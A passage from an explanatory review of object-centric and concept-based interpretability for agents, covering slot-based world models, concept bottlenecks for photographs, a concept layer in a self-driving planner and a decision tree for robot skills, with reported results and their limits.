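Unlike CDE, which needs a written description of each object, slot-based methods look for objects without labels or descriptions. They encode an image as a fixed number of vectors, called slots, and training encourages each slot to represent one object.

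The usual mechanism is Slot Attention, which Francesco Locatello and colleagues introduced in 2020. A network first computes features for each small region of the image. It then divides each region's attention among the slots in shares that add up to 1, so the slots compete for regions. Each slot is updated mainly from the regions where its share is large, and these two steps repeat a few times. During training, a decoder rebuilds the image from the slots, often by drawing a picture and a mask for each slot and adding up the masked pictures. Rebuilding the image is easiest if each slot represents one part of the scene.

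SPACE, the detector behind DINSA, stores an object's position and size in variables set aside for them. A slot has no such variables. It might contain 64 or 128 numbers, with position, colour and shape mixed together. Three things separate it from a concept:

- **No names.** None of its numbers stands for "height", so nobody can subtract one slot from another to get a distance.
- **No fixed order.** The cube may be in slot 2 in one episode and in slot 4 in the next. Researchers often start each frame from the previous frame's slots to keep the order stable within an episode.
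- **No guarantee of one object per slot.** A slot may combine the cube with part of the table.

To turn slots into concepts, researchers would have to identify the type of object in each slot and train a second network to read out that object's properties. DINSA identified object types from SPACE's encodings using clustering and a few labels.

### Slot agents in 3D scenes

Most recent slot agents use a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action, so that the agent can practise or plan without acting. In *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Nishimoto and Matsubara (2026) present STICA, which predicts the next set of slots and trains its policy on these predictions. They tested it in Safety Gym, a simulated 3D arena where the agent has a first-person view and must reach a marked area or press the correct button among obstacles,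 some of which move.

The table shows average rewards over three runs for four of the eight tasks, then the average for all eight. DreamerV3 and TWM also learn world models, but they use one representation for the whole scene. PPO has no world model. "Point" and "Car" are two robot bodies, and level 2 has more objects than level 1.

| Task | STICA | DreamerV3 | TWM | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal, level 1 | 13.6 | 19.1 | 9.9 | 5.0 |
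| Point, button, level 1 | 11.5 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| Car, goal, level 2 | 18.3 | 15.3 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Car, button, level 2 | 9.3 | 3.9 | 7.4 | 1.5 |
| All eight tasks | 12.4 | 10.2 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

STICA's lead is largest when the agent has to pick out one button among many, but the slots explain only part of it. When Nishimoto and Matsubara removed components in two of the button tasks, an object-based world model alone was only marginally better than TWM. Larger gains came from a policy that processes the slots with a transformer and learns to give more weight to relevant ones. Nishimoto and Matsubara also measured only reward, although Safety Gym was designed to count collisions and other unsafe events too.

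Objects constantly enter and leave the view in this arena. STICA's world model uses past frames, but according to its equations the policy receives only the current slots. An obstacle that has just moved out of view would no longer affect the agent's choice of action, unless the remaining slots contain information about it.

*Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues, 2026) tests a planning agent called COMET on eight tasks, including robot manipulation and the first-person shooter VizDoom. COMET compares possible action sequences by predicting how each would change the slots. Averaged over all tasks, it learned faster than its competitors early in training. It did best in simple scenes with one target among distractors, performed about as well as the others in VizDoom, and didn't outperform them at lifting a block.

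Results with robot arms were weaker, probably because the slot network sometimes merged the cube with the background. COMET trains this network on images from random play and then freezes it. An arm that moves at random rarely lifts a cube, so the training images probably included few of the scenes that matter most. LICORICE labels in rounds to avoid the same problem. Vakhitov and colleagues add that current slot methods handle clutter and occlusion in real scenes poorly.

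*Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov, 2026) allows a closer comparison between slots and a representation of the whole image. It presents ObjectZero, an earlier system from the same group, which builds on an existing planning algorithm and replaces its whole-image representation with slots. ObjectZero performed about as well as the original algorithm at reaching for an object and lifting a block.

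STICA and COMET both show which slots receive the most weight. In STICA's button tasks, for example, the weight falls mainly on the green target button. These displays have the same limits as the importance maps for Pong. Both papers call these weights "causal" but caution that they don't establish cause and effect.

### Named concepts for objects in photographs

*Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (Steinmann et al., 2025) shows how to give objects in real photographs readable descriptions. Its system, OCB, classifies images rather than choosing actions, but it is the closest counterpart outside games to SCoBots' object list.

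A pretrained detector proposes boxes. OCB discards those that are too small, too large, too uncertain or too similar to another box, then crops the image to each remaining one. SpLiCE, a method based on the image-and-text model CLIP, describes each crop and the whole image with a few weighted words, such as "fork" or "pelican", from a large vocabulary. OCB combines the descriptions and passes them to a linear layer, the only part that needs training.

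The table compares OCB with a concept bottleneck that describes only the whole image. The "larger" version of that baseline may use as many words as OCB. COCOLogic, SUN397 and PASCAL-VOC are collections of photographs. Scores are in percent and show accuracy for COCOLogic and SUN397 and mean average precision for PASCAL-VOC.

| Model | COCOLogic | SUN397 | PASCAL-VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 58.8 | 74.8 | 82.4 |
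| Whole image, larger | 60.0 | 74.9 | 82.9 |
| OCB with Segment Anything | 62.4 | 75.1 | 84.4 |
| OCB with Mask R-CNN | 68.8 | 75.3 | 85.8 |

The biggest gain is on COCOLogic, which Steinmann and colleagues created for this purpose. Its classes, such as "pair of pets", follow logical rules about which objects are present and how many. On SUN397, where many classes are scenes such as deserts, using objects hardly helps.

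On COCOLogic, most of OCB's gain disappears when Segment Anything replaces Mask R-CNN as the detector. Mask R-CNN had trained on the types of object that define the dataset's classes, while Segment Anything is a general-purpose model that outlines whatever it finds. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen would similarly have no detector trained on its particular objects. Accuracy on COCOLogic also fell once OCB used more than three objects, probably because faulty or duplicate boxes distorted the counts.

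OCB would need to preserve which words describe which object, and where each object is, before an agent could use it. Most of its ways of combining the objects' descriptions, such as adding them up, discard the link between words and objects. Concatenating the descriptions keeps that link but was generally less accurate than adding them up. OCB also passes on the words for each crop without the crop's position, so the final layer can count pets but can't determine whether the cat is left of the dog. Steinmann and colleagues leave relations between objects to future work.

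### A concept layer in a self-driving car

The best-measured concept layer in a physical machine is in CW-Net, a modified path planner for self-driving cars that Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) describe in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*. The original planner starts from a list of objects that the car's perception system has detected, generates several candidate paths, scores each one and takes the best. CW-Net replaces the final scoring layer with two new ones. The first outputs concepts such as "close to another vehicle", "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist", and the second computes the score from those concepts alone.

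In simulation, CW-Net drove as well as the original planner, with differences of less than 1% on every measure. Its concept detection was much less accurate, with an F-score of 0.31. It detected 77% of the cases in which a concept applied, but only 23% of its detections were correct.

A planner that relied on concepts this inaccurate should drive worse, so the concept values probably leak information about good paths. Kenny and colleagues trained both new layers together, partly to copy the original planner's choices, which would encourage leakage. They call the explanations causally faithful because the score depends only on the concept layer. That is true of the layer's values, but it doesn't guarantee that the value called "close to cyclist" measures closeness to a cyclist.

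The concepts were still useful on a closed test course. The car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the safety driver blamed the cone, but the display showed "approaching stopped vehicle" although no vehicle was there. When the team removed the cone, the car stopped at the same spot and the display showed a similar reading.

In another case, the car always stopped for a cyclist, yet the reading for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%, which made the driver more cautious. A later analysis found that the planner lacked suitable input features for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit the rider. Separate safety rules had stopped the car. As with the enemy's paddle in Pong, the readable layer revealed a fault that good performance had hidden.

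Kenny and colleagues also recreated the test-course events for 120 people online. Those who saw CW-Net's explanations rated their agreement with the driver's mistaken first idea at 3.37 on average, compared with 5.46 for those who saw a generic explanation. This is one of the few experiments with people who hadn't built the system. The explanations changed their minds in three chosen cases where the explanation was right. With so many false detections, it is just as important to know how people respond when the explanation is wrong.

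### A decision tree that chooses a robot's next skill

*ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest real-robot counterpart to SCoBots. It divides a task such as brewing coffee into skills, and a decision tree chooses the next skill from yes/no facts about the scene, for example whether a door is open or an object is inside a container. Other controllers carry out the movements. Because the tree only picks from a list of skills, it avoids the problem of continuous actions.

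A language model proposes the concepts for each task. A vision-language model such as GPT-5.1 then checks every concept in every recorded image. A small layer on top of a fixed image encoder is trained to reproduce the answers, so the robot doesn't need the vision-language model while it works. Because a single image may not show what has already happened, the tree can also receive the concepts from the previous step. For example, in the bread-heating task, the robot uses the same skill more than once and has to track which stage it has reached.

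The four tasks were storing fruit and snacks, heating bread, preparing iced cola and brewing coffee. Wen and colleagues report that their method had the highest overall completion rates among those they compared, including a vision-language model that chose skills directly. The gains were clearest on the harder tasks. They also corrected wrong decisions by changing the value of a single concept, but they present these corrections as case studies and did not measure how often they work.

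ConceptTree learns from expert examples instead of reward. A second loss trains its concept layer to help predict the expert's skill, which could encourage leakage, where concept values carry information beyond the concepts themselves. ConceptTree also has no object list, so it predicts "the bread is in the oven" directly from the image, without first locating the bread and the oven. If the prediction is wrong, an engineer can correct it but can't tell whether the robot missed the bread, mistook another object for it or misjudged where it was.

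### Reading concepts out of large robot policies

Many of the newest robot policies are vision-language-action models, which build on large pretrained models and turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) notes that it remains unclear how strongly their actions depend on the words of the instruction. A concept layer could help answer that, but none of these policies appears to have one.

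Researchers have instead searched for concepts inside trained models with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, link such features to events in a robot's movement and find that changing the features affects the robot's behaviour. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) applies the same tool to a driving model and reports that adjusting the features can improve its driving without retraining. This approach leaves the original policy's performance intact. But the policy doesn't have to act through the features, so deleting one may not remove the information it represents.

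### Which links work in three dimensions

The systems cover different parts of the chain from objects to relations to actions:

| System | Objects | Relations | Choice of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDE | Masks, used only as training targets | None named | Neural network, continuous movements |
| STICA and COMET | Unnamed slots | Inside a neural network | Neural network |
| OCB | Named, in real photographs | None | None |
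| CW-Net | List from the car's perception system | Named, but often wrong | Scores for candidate paths |
| ConceptTree | No separate list | Yes/no facts predicted from the image | Readable tree that picks skills |

Pretrained detectors can find and describe objects in photographs, at least when the objects resemble those they trained on, and a readable tree can choose among a robot's skills. The step between these two has the least support. None of these systems detects objects in a camera image, locates them in space and computes a named relation from their positions, such as "the gripper is 12 centimetres above the cup". CW-Net's concepts come closest, but a neural network estimates them and gets many of them wrong.

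None of them has a readable rule for continuous movement either. ConceptTree leaves movement to separate controllers, and CW-Net's candidate paths come from an ordinary neural network. No one appears to have repeated in 3D the SCoBots experiment that found and removed a shortcut in Pong. ConceptTree's tasks would suit such a test. A cup that always stands beside the coffee machine during training could serve as the misleading cue, as the enemy's paddle did in Pong.
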